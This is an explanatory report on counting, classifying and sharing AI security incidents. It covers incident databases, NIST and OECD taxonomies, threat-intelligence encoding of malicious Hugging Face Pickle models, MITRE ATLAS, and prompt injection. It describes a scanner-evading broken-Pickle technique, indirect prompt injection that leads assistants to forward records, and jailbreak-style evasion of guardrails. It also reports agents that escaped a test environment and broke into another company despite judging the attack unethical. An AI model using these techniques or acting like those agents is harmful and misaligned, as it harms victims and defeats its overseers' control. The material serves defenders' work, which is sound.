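Its main example is how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users raised the subject. The paper combines OpenAI's published figures with estimates of chatbot use to estimate that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations in which users raised self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's, and the paper's model gave only a 58.6% probability that the rate was falling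 while use grew. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, so its count rose sixfold while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds.

Attacks are much harder to measure in this way, because attackers don't register their attempts and victims rarely publicise the ones that fail. The same paper examined how many large financial companies suffered data breaches from AI-enabled attacks. The AIID had one matching entry for the year ending in October 2024 and two for the year ending in October 2025. Verizon's annual breach reports counted 117 breaches at large financial organisations in the first period and 50 in the second, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In most of those cases Verizon did not know the organisation's size, so the fall among large organisations may not be real.

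No source separated breaches in which attackers had used AI from other breaches. The researchers assumed that sophisticated attackers now use AI almost everywhere, so the question became one about cyberattacks in general. Nobody knew how many attacks had been attempted, either. The researchers judged the trend unclassifiable, which seems right.

A rough substitute for exposure can be misleading too. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure to deepfakes from the number of stars on eight deepfake programs on GitHub. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they found that the risk had shifted upwards in March 2022, about a year before incidents surged. A star shows that somebody liked or bookmarked a program, not that they used it to defraud anyone, so the date is quite uncertain. The companies that run AI services hold better figures, and *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*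 (2026) argues that governments should require those companies to share usage data with researchers.

Meanwhile, people draw large conclusions from the totals. Abraham and colleagues report that the AIID wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian presented this in a headline as the finding of a study.

The number of incidents reported can depend as much on what counts as an incident as on what attackers do. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, but by his own tally the true number is probably over 80. The range is wider for misuse. In his workshop slides, McGregor proposed counting a security incident whenever a hosted model answers a request it is not supposed to answer. A popular chatbot might produce thousands of such incidents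 in a day, and McGregor warns that "we are approaching an infinity".

### Surveys and estimates of missing cases

Researchers can also ask people directly. A survey can uncover incidents that victims never published, although it can't uncover those they never noticed.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* draws on interviews with 42 people who work on AI risk and safety and a questionnaire completed by 44, most of whom were also interviewed. Participants were asked how they keep track of incidents, not how many attacks their organisations had suffered. Interviewees relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, and said that these did not reliably show whether a type of incident was becoming more common. The questionnaire is harder to interpret because the labels on its scale may be reversed. Of the 44 respondents, 23 chose 4 or 5 for knowing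 which harms were increasing, and 5 is labelled "very easy", but the paper's text describes this as one of the hardest tasks.

Forecasts are sometimes repeated as if they were survey results. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, the Gartner analyst Craig Porter predicts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of company policy, such as sharing too much information, rather than from malicious attacks. His figure is not a count of past incidents.

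Fraud surveys show how large the unreported share can be. Research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017 found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that rate still held, there would be about 20 times as many victims as complaints. Whether it applies to victims of AI-enabled fraud is unknown, and companies have different reasons from consumers for staying silent.

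Another method uses the overlap between two lists. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many of a second catch have marks. The estimate of the total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of cases on both.

In an invented example, one list has 60 attacks on AI systems, another has 40, and 12 attacks appear on both. The second list includes 12 of the first list's 60, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all attacks, its 40 entries are a fifth of the total, so N = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200. The two lists contain 88 different attacks, which leaves an estimated 112 on neither list. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap, and would be 300 with eight shared attacks instead of 12.

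The method assumes that an attack's presence on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. Lists that draw on the same press coverage break this assumption. Suppose there were 200 attacks, but newspapers covered only 80 of them. If the first list includes 60 of those 80 and the second includes 40, they would share about 30 by chance, and the formula gives (60 × 40) / 30 = 80. This is the number of attacks the newspapers covered, and it leaves out the other 120.

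According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the AIID and the OECD monitor probably draw on largely the same sources, so an estimate from their overlap would tend to be too low. But if researchers fail to recognise that two differently worded entries describe the same attack, the overlap m is too small and the estimate N too large. Duplicates in the OECD monitor would inflate the estimate further.

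A press-based list and a confidential one would make a better pair for estimating the total number of incidents, since a victim can report to an ISAC without any journalist hearing of it. But organisations that report in confidence may try hardest to keep attacks out of the news, which would make the overlap between the lists too small and the estimate too high. Someone would also have to match the records, and confidential channels remove the names and details needed to do so.

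## Classifying an AI security incident

Anyone who counts attacks on AI systems must first decide which events to include. If an AI assistant forwards customer records, one organisation may classify the incident as a cyberattack and another as a product fault. The classification can determine who investigates, which form they fill in and whether other defenders learn how the attack worked.

### Attack, misuse or accident

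*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's May workshop, proposes two categories. "AI under attack" covers incidents in which somebody compromises the security of an AI system. Its examples include prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft and break-ins at the cloud services that run AI. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from using an AI system, or from its failure, without such a compromise. Its examples include a model that helps someone make a bioweapon, false answers, and reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

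The definition used for attacks comes from CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. An event qualifies if, without lawful authority, it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, another system that the AI system enabled or created, or information stored on any of these systems.

Imminent danger is enough to meet this definition, even if no harm occurs. The definition is still narrower than the one Bieringer and colleagues took from conventional security, which includes events that "potentially" jeopardise a system. The words "without lawful authority" exclude a company's own authorised testers. The definition is less clear about what it covers beyond the model. A mail account that an assistant operates might count as a system the AI "enabled", but this is debatable.

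NIST's working definition of misuse and malfunction requires that the AI system caused harm, whereas an attack can count as an incident if it only creates imminent danger. For example, if a hostile email almost makes an assistant forward customer records and an employee stops it at the last moment, that is an incident. If the assistant almost forwards the same records through its own mistake, that is not an incident, even though the customers were in just as much danger.

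McGregor divides AI incidents into three groups: security incidents, in which the AI system is the target; misuse, in which people cause harm intentionally; and accidents, in which nobody intends the harm. Separating misuse from accidents is helpful because they need different responses. A provider can ban a fraudster's account, but banning users won't fix a model that gives dangerous medical advice to honest patients. McGregor uses Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of a security incident, even though the visible result was a series of offensive tweets.

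McGregor's groups overlap because he argues that misuse "maps to security in the presence of guardrails", which are rules or filters meant to stop a model from doing certain things. Suppose a fraudster asks a company's hosted model to write an email that impersonates a bank. If the company allows such requests, the model has worked as intended and the event is only misuse. If the company forbids them and the fraudster succeeds by claiming to train bank staff, he has got past a control, much as an intruder gets past a login page. McGregor would count that as a security incident.

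This rule sends the case to the people who can repair the guardrail. But if the fraudster produced the same email with an unrestricted model on his own computer, there would be no security incident, even though the bank's customers would be just as likely to fall for it. A provider with few rules would also have few security incidents. Outsiders may be unable to apply the rule, since they often don't know which requests a provider forbids.

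The NIST categories have a similar overlap. Raunak and Cihon's list of misuse includes a state actor that uses several accounts with an AI provider to run cyber operations. But if the state's hackers deceive the model to get its help, their prompts could also count as adversarial inputs, which are on the list of attacks.

### One record or two

The OECD's 29-field format is meant for AI incidents of all kinds. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that security incidents need additional information or a separate process. Bieringer and colleagues make a similar argument, but they worked with the article's authors, so the two sources aren't independent.

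The article gives the example of a camera system that fails to recognise people with certain facial features. This harms those people even if nobody attacks the system. But if the same camera guards a house, an intruder might alter his features so that it doesn't recognise him. Whoever handles that report needs to know how easy the disguise is, how many people know about it, how common the camera is and whether other products contain the same components. These details help the handler decide whether to publish a warning at once or let the maker fix the camera first, but the OECD format does not include them.

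The article also warns against imposing security requirements on everyone who reports an AI incident. An AI product can kill people without anyone intending it, just as contaminated lettuce can kill people without anyone attacking the food supply. A person who reports an injury by a robot should not have to document an attack if none occurred.

The proposed solution is either to add fields that apply only to security incidents, or to flag these incidents and handle them in a parallel process compatible with the common format. Even with separate processes, staff would need a clear way to move a case from safety to security. For example, in one accident the article describes, a British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a licence plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. Nobody attacked the camera, but the mistake suggests that someone could get a neighbour fined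 by wearing the neighbour's plate number.

The article is less convincing when it claims that all security incidents are harm events. That claim contradicts the playbook's definition and would exclude attacks that a defence stopped just before they caused harm.

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) argue that countries should agree on a common format for recording AI incidents before they build their own reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly. Governments could then learn from harms in other countries and identify high-risk systems more easily.

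There is also a practical argument for starting with one incident record. When a company discovers that its assistant has forwarded customer records, it may not yet know about the hidden instructions. Staff who have to choose between a safety form and a security form may well pick the wrong one. With a common record, they could start with what they know and add the security fields once they find the email. This is close to the first of the article's two options, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems.

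### What the main taxonomies record

In this field, a taxonomy is a set of labels that people attach to incidents so that others can search for and compare them. The AIID's two most prominent taxonomies were not designed to describe attacks.

The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Perset and colleagues count 70 criteria in it, including the AI system, sector, location and type of harm. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, an event qualifies as an AI harm only if it involves someone who was harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link to that system's behaviour.

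The taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. Paeth and colleagues report that labelers still disagree after several rounds of improved definitions and examples, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differ. With intangible harm, labelers may not be able to tell whether the harm happened or only could have happened.

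GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures) covers the technical side of an incident. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for cases where outsiders have only incomplete reports. "Goal" means what the AI system was for, such as translation or face recognition. "Method" means how its makers built it, for example with a particular kind of neural network. "Failure" means the technical reason the system went wrong, such as training data that did not represent the people it served.

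To label an incident, an expert starts with the AI system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the news report. The expert then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal to see what methods those systems used and why they failed. Using this history and general technical knowledge, the expert can suggest a likely method and then a likely cause of the failure. Each label includes the supporting passage from the report, an explanation, and a rating of "known" or "potential".

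Later labellers treat past labels as evidence, so an early mistake could spread, but others can use the attached passages and explanations to find and correct it. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor labelled, about 51% of the labels were tentative, marked only as "potential", and the average incident had almost four technical causes.

Krawczyk and colleagues describe GMF correctly in one part of their paper, but elsewhere they mistakenly write that it records what the adversary intended and how the attack was executed. GMF goals describe what AI products do, not what motivates attackers. In the Chinese tax fraud that Tuovinen and Halunen found, the GMF goal would presumably be face recognition, whereas the criminals' goal was to profit from false invoices.

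GMF is a poor fit for many cases of misuse because they involve no technical failure. As Paeth and colleagues acknowledge, a program that produces a convincing deepfake has done what its makers designed it to do.

Few incidents have either set of labels. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AIID held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 (less than 29%) had CSET labels and 188 (about a quarter) had GMF labels. In 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries still had only the core fields. A search by label therefore misses most of the database, and a count of labelled incidents depends partly on which incidents the labellers got to.

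Automated labels can cover more of the AI Incident Database (AIID). The MIT AI Risk Repository's AI Incident Tracker classifies AIID incidents by risk type, cause and EU AI Act risk level. It rates the severity of ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to human rights violations. It also assesses national security impact in five categories, along with the novelty, imminence and autonomy of the threat.

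The tracker gives a confidence rating for its classifications, but a classification with a high rating can still be wrong. To measure accuracy, researchers have to compare a sample of the labels with the judgements of people who have read the same reports. Those judgements are an imperfect standard, since Paeth and colleagues found that people disagree. Until researchers have made this comparison, they would do better to use the labels to find incidents worth reading about than to count attacks.

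Other schemes describe attacks more directly. Krawczyk and colleagues collect several, which sort attacks by:

- how much the attacker knows about the model, from full access to its internals down to seeing only its answers;
- whether the attacker wants any wrong answer or a particular one;
- whether the attack happens during training, through a change to the model, or once the system is in use;
- whether the attacker alters digital data or a physical object, such as a road sign.

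These distinctions can change what a defender does. For example, if an attacker succeeded by seeing only a model's answers, keeping the model's weights secret would not have prevented the attack.

Krawczyk and colleagues also describe a taxonomy of AI vulnerabilities by Pispa and others. It classifies each vulnerability by the stage of the system's life at which it arises, the qualities it affects, such as accuracy or privacy, and the severity of the effect, on a seven-level scale that ends with full control by the attacker. An altered road sign that fools a self-driving car would exploit a deployment weakness that affects accuracy and safety, and the labels would be the same whether this happened in a laboratory demonstration or a real crash.

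### The fields in a report

Bieringer and colleagues included a detailed form for AI security incidents in the first version of their paper. To design it, they asked twelve industry experts what it should include, compared the answers with existing databases, and refined the form in several rounds of discussion. Three of the researchers then tried it on known incidents. The form has 30 numbered entries, although the paper mentions 26 questions.

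In the forwarded-records case, the company would enter the assistant's exact model version, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its intended use, and any data, weights or code from elsewhere. It would then describe the attack, the access different people had, and the protections in place. Finally, it would record the harm, the effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the likelihood that other systems have the same weakness.

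Bieringer and colleagues called the 26 questions a wish list and were open to a shorter version, since 26 may be too many for a company to answer during an emergency. Some answers are also trade secrets, so they suggested leaving out model weights or using a trusted third party as an intermediary.

Only seven of the OECD framework's 29 elements are required: the title, the description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date and the product's name and version are optional, so a report could meet the requirements but omit when an attack happened and which system it affected.

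The framework contains little about attacks partly because of the sources it drew on. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible elements from an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, a portal for product recalls, the OECD's incident monitor and the AIID, none of which is primarily a security database.

| What an analyst wants to know about the forwarded records | Bieringer and colleagues' first version | OECD framework |
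|---|---|---|
| Which model and version was the company using? | Separate fields | Optional field |
| Did somebody cause this on purpose? | Separate field | "Intentional misuse" is part of one possible answer |
| What type of attack was it? | Separate field | Only in free text |
| What did the hostile email contain? | No separate field, but room for comments | No separate field, but the submitter can upload it |
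| Which protections did the attacker get past? | Separate field | Only in free text |
| What traces should other companies search for? | No separate field | No separate field |
| Who was the attacker? | No separate field | No separate field |
| Could the attack work on other systems? | Separate field | No separate field, but optional steps to reproduce it |
| How much harm did it cause? | Separate field | Separate fields for severity, type and amount |

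The Bieringer form is much better for understanding why an attack worked. But neither has a dedicated place for indicators of compromise.

A planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, builds on the OECD framework. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* reports that in May 2026 the working draft had 36 elements in five groups, the largest of which describes the harm. The elements may still change, because the text had three more draft stages to pass before publication, which is planned for October 2027.

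The draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm". It explicitly includes near misses, which are at most hazards under the OECD's definitions.

Garris, who edits the draft, presents it as a complement to security frameworks such as CVE and MITRE ATLAS because it describes the AI system and the harm thoroughly. An analyst would therefore probably still need other sources for the weakness and the attacker's method. The standard will not specify who must report an incident, when, or to whom, so a company could adopt the format and never send a report.

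### Three events under five schemes

This table shows how these schemes differ when applied to ShadowRay, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The classifications follow from the schemes' definitions, but some are debatable.

| | ShadowRay | GTG-1002 | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's two categories | AI under attack | Misuse, and arguably also an attack because the operators deceived Claude | Malfunction for OpenAI; possibly AI under attack for Hugging Face |
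| McGregor's three groups | Security | Misuse that is also a security incident, because the operators got past guardrails | Accident for OpenAI; security for Hugging Face if the systems entered count as AI |
| The OECD.AI article's division | AI security | Offensive AI, meaning the use of AI to attack | Unclear, because no human attacker intended it |
| CSET's conditions for AI harm | Probably not met | Probably met | Probably met |
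| Bieringer and colleagues' first version | Fits two definitions | Outside its scope | Unclear, and the form does not handle systems with several models |

ShadowRay is the easiest case for NIST, since it was a compromise of AI infrastructure. It probably does not meet the CSET conditions, because the harm did not come from an AI system's behaviour. The attackers mostly wanted computing power. ShadowRay could fit two categories in Bieringer and colleagues' first version. The definition of an AI system there includes supporting software and hardware, so an attack on an AI server can be an AI security incident. But a separate category covers security incidents that affect an AI system and not its model, and ShadowRay fits that too unless the attackers tampered with or stole a model.

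For Anthropic, the GTG-1002 incident was misuse of a product, made possible by deception, while the organisations that the group broke into experienced an ordinary intrusion carried out unusually fast. The playbook's definition might not cover those organisations' servers, because the servers were not necessarily AI systems or connected to one.

The Hugging Face attack is the hardest to put in a single category. For OpenAI, it was mainly a malfunction, because no person had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI had to find out why the agents behaved as they did and how they got out of the test environment. Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion and had to stop the intruder, revoke stolen credentials and check what the agents had accessed, just as it would have with a human intruder.

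OpenAI was also a victim, since its agents exploited a flaw in software that the company ran internally. An investigator who recorded the incident only as a malfunction could leave out that flaw, which other users of the software would need to know about.

Schemes that depend on intent face a further problem, because agents joined in after recognising that the attack was unethical. The attack was an accident if only human intentions count, but it looks more like a deliberate attack, though not one that OpenAI ordered, if an agent's intentions count too. McGregor's groups do not settle this. The Bieringer form includes a question about whether "an entity or a person" caused the incident purposely, and "entity" might include an agent.

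A database could avoid some of these problems by keeping separate but linked records for the developer and the victim. Each record could state what that organisation lost, whose system caused the damage and whether any person intended it, or mark any of these as unknown. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it could have recorded an intrusion by an AI agent whose owner was unknown. OpenAI could have added its own record of a malfunction after tracing the attack to its agents, and Hugging Face's entry would still have been correct.

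## Turning an incident record into threat intelligence

ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face and published its evidence in detail. The case shows how an analyst can turn an incident record into a warning for other defenders.

### Checking the record

Many developers save models in Pickle, a Python file format. A Pickle file lists instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and some of these can run any code the file's author chooses. Loading a model from an unknown source can therefore run malicious code. In both models, the Pickle file began with code that opened a reverse shell to a fixed network address. Hugging Face scans uploads with Picklescan, which had not flagged either model.

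An analyst first looks for the most direct account of the event. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on the software supply chain, mentions the fixed address but does not give it, so a defender who read only that entry could not search for it. ReversingLabs examined the files itself and lists the address. It also sells a product that detects such files, so its account calls for some caution, but Hugging Face's response supports it. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reports that Hugging Face removed the models and improved Picklescan.

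The analyst then separates what the firm observed from what it inferred. When ReversingLabs took the files apart, it saw the reverse shell and found that the models used 7z compression instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, so PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them. It inferred that the compression was probably why Picklescan had missed them. It also thought the models looked like a trial of a new method, since they did not imitate any popular model. Nothing in its account shows that anyone loaded either model, so the analyst can record that malicious files were available for download, but not that they infected anyone.

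Both Pickle files were also broken, so rebuilding the object failed soon after the malicious code ran. To test whether this fooled scanners, ReversingLabs made a Pickle file that wrote a harmless text file, and a copy with one extra byte just before the end. Picklescan warned about the first file but only reported an error for the second, because it checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python wrote the text file both times because it runs the instructions in order and reached the fault only afterwards. Anyone can repeat this test, so it is stronger evidence than the firm's explanation about compression.

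The analyst can now extract the indicators:

| What it identifies | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Archive in the repository glockr1/ballr7 | SHA-1 hash 1733506c584dd6801accf7f58dc92a4a1285db1f |
| Pickle file from that archive | SHA-1 hash 79601f536b1b351c695507bf37236139f42201b0 |
| Archive in a repository of the account who-r-u0000 | SHA-1 hash 0dcc38fc90eca38810805bb03b9f6bb44945bbc0 |
| Pickle file from that archive | SHA-1 hash 85c898c5db096635a21a9e8b5be0a58648205b47 |
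| Server that the reverse shell contacted | 107.173.7[.]141 |

It helps to have hashes of both the archive and the Pickle file for each model. If the attacker packed the same Pickle file into a new archive, only the archive's hash would change. A scanner would have to unpack the archive to check the Pickle file's hash.

Acting on some indicators could do more harm than good. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a table from the security firm NSFOCUS, which investigated four network addresses after examining nine malicious models from one Hugging Face user. Two of the addresses belonged to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea and had no recorded attacks. The most recent recorded attacks from the other two were in 2019 and 2022. A company that blocked all four without checking might cut off a university without stopping any attackers.

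### Techniques, confidence and STIX

Next, the analyst maps the attacker's actions to techniques. The upload fits "AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model" in ATLAS. The Python code that runs on the victim's machine fits T1059 in ATT&CK, which covers the abuse of command and script interpreters. The analyst should leave out credential theft because, although a reverse shell would let an attacker steal passwords, there is no evidence that this happened.

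MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* lists a talk on how the threat intelligence company Recorded Future extracts techniques from public reports, by hand and with AI. The speakers emphasise separating what a person did from what malware did automatically. In the Hugging Face case, a person presumably uploaded the models, but everything ReversingLabs saw in the files would have run automatically.

A mapping should also state which version of the catalogue it uses. According to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK split its "Defense Evasion" tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". ATLAS still had "Defense Evasion" in May. An analyst recording that a broken file got past a scanner can therefore use "Defense Evasion" in ATLAS but has to choose between the two new tactics in ATT&CK.

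STIX lets the analyst attach a confidence value from 0 to 100 to each object. The hashes might get 95, because anyone with the files can check them. The idea that the models were only a trial might get 40. A single score for the whole report would hide this difference.

The analyst then encodes the case as a set of linked objects:

| STIX object | Content in this case | Link to other objects |
|---|---|---|
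| Malware | The reverse shell in the model files | "Uses" the attack patterns; "communicates with" the network address |
| Indicators | One each for the four hashes and the address | Each "indicates" the malware |
| Attack patterns | The ATLAS and ATT&CK techniques | The malware's "uses" links point here |
| Course of action | Scan broken Pickle files too, and refuse untrusted ones | "Mitigates" the malware |
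| Report | Title, publication date and summary | Refers to all of the above |

Each link is also an object, so the analyst can give it its own date and confidence level. An indicator needs a start date and may have an end date, after which recipients should stop relying on it. The network address should have an early end date, since a hosting company may later rent it to a harmless customer.

STIX has no standard object for an AI model or a prompt, so the analyst has to describe the model as an ordinary file. This works for a Pickle file that contains malicious code, but it would work less well for a poisoned model, where the danger is in the weights.

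Before sending anything, the analyst sets limits on how far recipients may share it. Many organisations use the Traffic Light Protocol for this. Its red label limits sharing to named recipients, amber to the recipient's organisation and its clients, and green to a wider community. Clear sets no limit. ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025 and made the case public on 6 February (ReversingLabs, 2025). Between those dates, amber would have been sensible, because a public description of the scanner's flaw could have helped other attackers before Hugging Face fixed it. After publication, the indicators could be labelled clear.

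Existing tools can distribute much of this information. ThreatQ, a commercial platform, imports ATLAS data as attack patterns, incidents, reports and other objects, according to its *MITRE ATLAS CDF User Guide*. MISP, an open-source sharing platform, also includes ATLAS techniques. A company that uses either can label an AI attack with ATLAS techniques without buying a separate system.

### From a warning to a defence

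The quickest way for a company to use the warning is to search its download folders for the four hashes and its network logs for the address, including logs from before ReversingLabs published them. It can also block both, although Hugging Face removed the models less than 24 hours after the report.

A rule that detects behaviour should last longer than one that matches a file's hash. ReversingLabs' product has separate rules for Pickle data that can run code, start new processes or open network connections, and these files triggered all three. The rules would also catch a new file with a different hash if it did the same things. They may raise false alarms, because some legitimate models include code. ReversingLabs recommends that developers document and approve such code and keep it separate from the model data.

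A security team can repeat the firm's experiment to test its own scanner. The team makes a Pickle file that only writes a line of text, adds the extra byte and checks whether the scanner raises a warning. If it doesn't, the team has found a gap without handling any malware.

The case might also give a company reason to stop accepting Pickle files from strangers and use a format such as safetensors, which stores a model's weights without executable code. Picklescan relies on a list of dangerous functions, and the security firm Checkmarx found functions missing from it that could also run code. Fixing how the scanner handles broken files does not solve that problem.

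### When an attacker changes the file

Changing one letter is enough to prevent an exact hash match. The SHA-1 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 2fd4e1c6, but changing "dog" to "cog" produces a hash that begins de9f2c7f. Adding one byte to a model file also changes its hash.

Similarity hashing could still connect the old and new versions, because their codes would be similar. These two 16-bit codes are invented:

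| File | Code |
|---|---|
| Known malicious file | 1011 0010 1110 0101 |
| New file | 1011 0110 1100 0001 |

The codes differ in three positions, the 6th, 11th and 14th. This count is their Hamming distance. Two unrelated codes would differ in about eight positions on average, so the new file may well be a reworked version of the old one.

The defender has to choose the distance at which to raise an alarm. If unrelated files get codes that behave like random ones, the number of false alarms follows from counting how many of the 65,536 possible codes are close enough to the malicious one:

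| Largest distance that raises an alarm | The new file | False alarms among 100,000 unrelated files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Missed | About 2 |
| 2 | Missed | About 209 |
| 3 | Caught | About 1,064 |
| 5 | Caught | About 10,506 |

Longer codes produce far fewer chance matches, but harmless models are often related to others, because developers routinely make new models by adjusting popular ones. If an attacker adds a short malicious program to a popular model, the code for the whole file will be closest to the harmless original's, because nearly all of the bytes are the same. The same program hidden in a different model could get a completely different code. It is probably better to extract the malicious program first and compare only that.

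Krawczyk and colleagues also propose comparing other features, including weights, model architecture, dataset samples, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. Deep hashing turns such features into short binary codes. They also want indicators for altered training scripts and suspicious patterns in training data. They suggest looking for exact matches first and similar ones afterwards, since fast methods tend to be less accurate.

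Some attacks leave very little evidence to compare. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) demonstrated "Sleepy Pickle", in which code in a Pickle file changes a model as it loads, either by altering some of the weights or by replacing the functions that handle inputs and outputs. Trail of Bits warns that such attacks can occur without conventional indicators of compromise. A check of the stored weights could find nothing wrong, because the tampering happens only in memory.

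### How MITRE ATLAS turns cases into techniques

ATLAS records attackers' behaviour rather than their files. It opened in June 2021 with 13 case studies, according to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021). CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* lists 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the release of 27 May 2026. EC-Council, a training organisation that cites MITRE, gives 170 techniques because it includes sub-techniques, and also lists 35 mitigations.

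Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are "AI Model Access", which covers how an attacker reaches a model, and "AI Attack Staging", which covers preparations such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

A case study starts with a report from MITRE staff or an outside contributor. The writer divides the event into steps and gives each one a tactic, a technique and a short description. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, shows one case with 18 steps and 17 techniques. Five of those steps are preparation that the target could not have seen. Since late 2021, each technique's page has also shown examples from these steps, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), so a defender can start with a technique and find the cases that involved it.

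ATLAS labels each case study as an incident, in which an attacker used a method against a real target, or an exercise, in which researchers or a company's testers showed that the method could work. CyberDefenders wrongly describes all the case studies as real attacks. Its own opening example is a Microsoft exercise from 2020, in which the company's testers fooled an internal model that allocated cloud resources. A reader who treats exercises as incidents will overestimate how much attackers have done. Exercises are still worth including, because defenders can learn of a threat from them before the first attack.

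In September 2025, MITRE extended this distinction to techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity:

- A "feasible" technique has worked in research.
- A "demonstrated" technique has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- A "realized" technique is one that an attacker has used in a real incident.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported in May that ATLAS's website now has a filter for these levels. A small security team can use it to deal with "realized" techniques first. But one known incident is enough for that label, so the label does not show how common a technique is. A technique that attackers use but no victim reports stays at "demonstrated".

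Cunningham and Dotter also announced monthly releases. MITRE had published only three updates in 2024, in January, March and October, so a case from April could have taken half a year to appear. Between 2024 and spring 2026, MITRE's project with industry helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies.

The project also helped to produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report. This is probably the investigation that MITRE (2026) published on 9 February into OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks on its user's computer without constant supervision. The report covers four cases from 25 January to 3 February, so it came out six days after the latest one:

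- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read stored passwords and keys, and took control of the isolated environment in which the agent ran.
- Researchers published a poisoned "skill", an add-on for the agent, that could run code on users' machines.
- A researcher found that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer. This flaw has a number, CVE-2026-25253.
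- HiddenLayer showed that text on a web page could turn the agent into a tool that takes orders from an attacker's server.

MITRE mapped the four cases to ATLAS and found that prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration recurred. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". Identifying them is useful because a defence against a step that several attacks share can stop all of them.

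However, all four cases came from researchers, so the recurring steps show what researchers tried in one fortnight, and attackers may prefer something else. Trellix, a security company, has since described real attackers who target OpenClaw users. Some trick people into pasting a command or installing a fake companion tool, which installs password-stealing malware. This attack needs no prompt injection. Trellix also reports attackers who hide instructions in emails and documents, much as the researchers did on a web page.

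The rapid report's advice is also incomplete. It lists the mitigation for changes to an agent's configuration, one of the recurring techniques, as still under investigation. ATLAS also offers less help with detection than ATT&CK. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that ATT&CK has 1,770 analytics, or descriptions of how to detect particular behaviour, for ordinary company systems. MITRE's counts for ATLAS have no category for analytics, so defenders mostly have to write their own detection rules.

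### Sharing a prompt injection

HiddenLayer's demonstration left some conventional traces because the agent downloaded a script and contacted a server, but many prompt injections leave none. When the AI assistant in the earlier example forwards customer records, the only malicious object is an email. A hash of its text would stop matching if the attacker changed "please forward" to "kindly send". The sender's address would be useful only until the attacker opened another account.

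The victim can still share a good deal:

- **The technique.** In ATLAS, these would be indirect prompt injection and exfiltration through an agent's tools.
- **The conditions.** The assistant could read email from strangers, open customer records and send messages without anyone's approval. A company whose assistant lacks one of these abilities can worry less.
- **A test case.** The victim can write a harmless email that asks the assistant to forward a fake record to a test mailbox. Recipients should send it many times before they conclude that their own assistant is safe.
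- **A log pattern.** The assistant reads a message from an outside sender and, during the same task, sends an attachment to an address that the company has never written to.

A recipient can use the log pattern only if its logs connect the assistant's actions to the material it had just read. LOLAI Project, a community catalogue of ways to abuse AI tools, recommends keeping agents' execution logs and alerting when an agent calls tools in an unexpected pattern. Simpler queries can at least find the agents. Mikhalov's *Hunting OpenClaw* documents the network port OpenClaw listens on and the commands that start it. A security team can search for these to learn which employees have installed it, but not whether anyone has attacked them.

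MITRE's project with industry has also begun to write such tests. Its first scenarios are prompt injections against company chatbots, and users can choose which model to attack. Cunningham and Dotter said in May that MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for imitating attackers.

The different kinds of information go out of date at very different speeds. The last column is a rough judgement, not a measurement:

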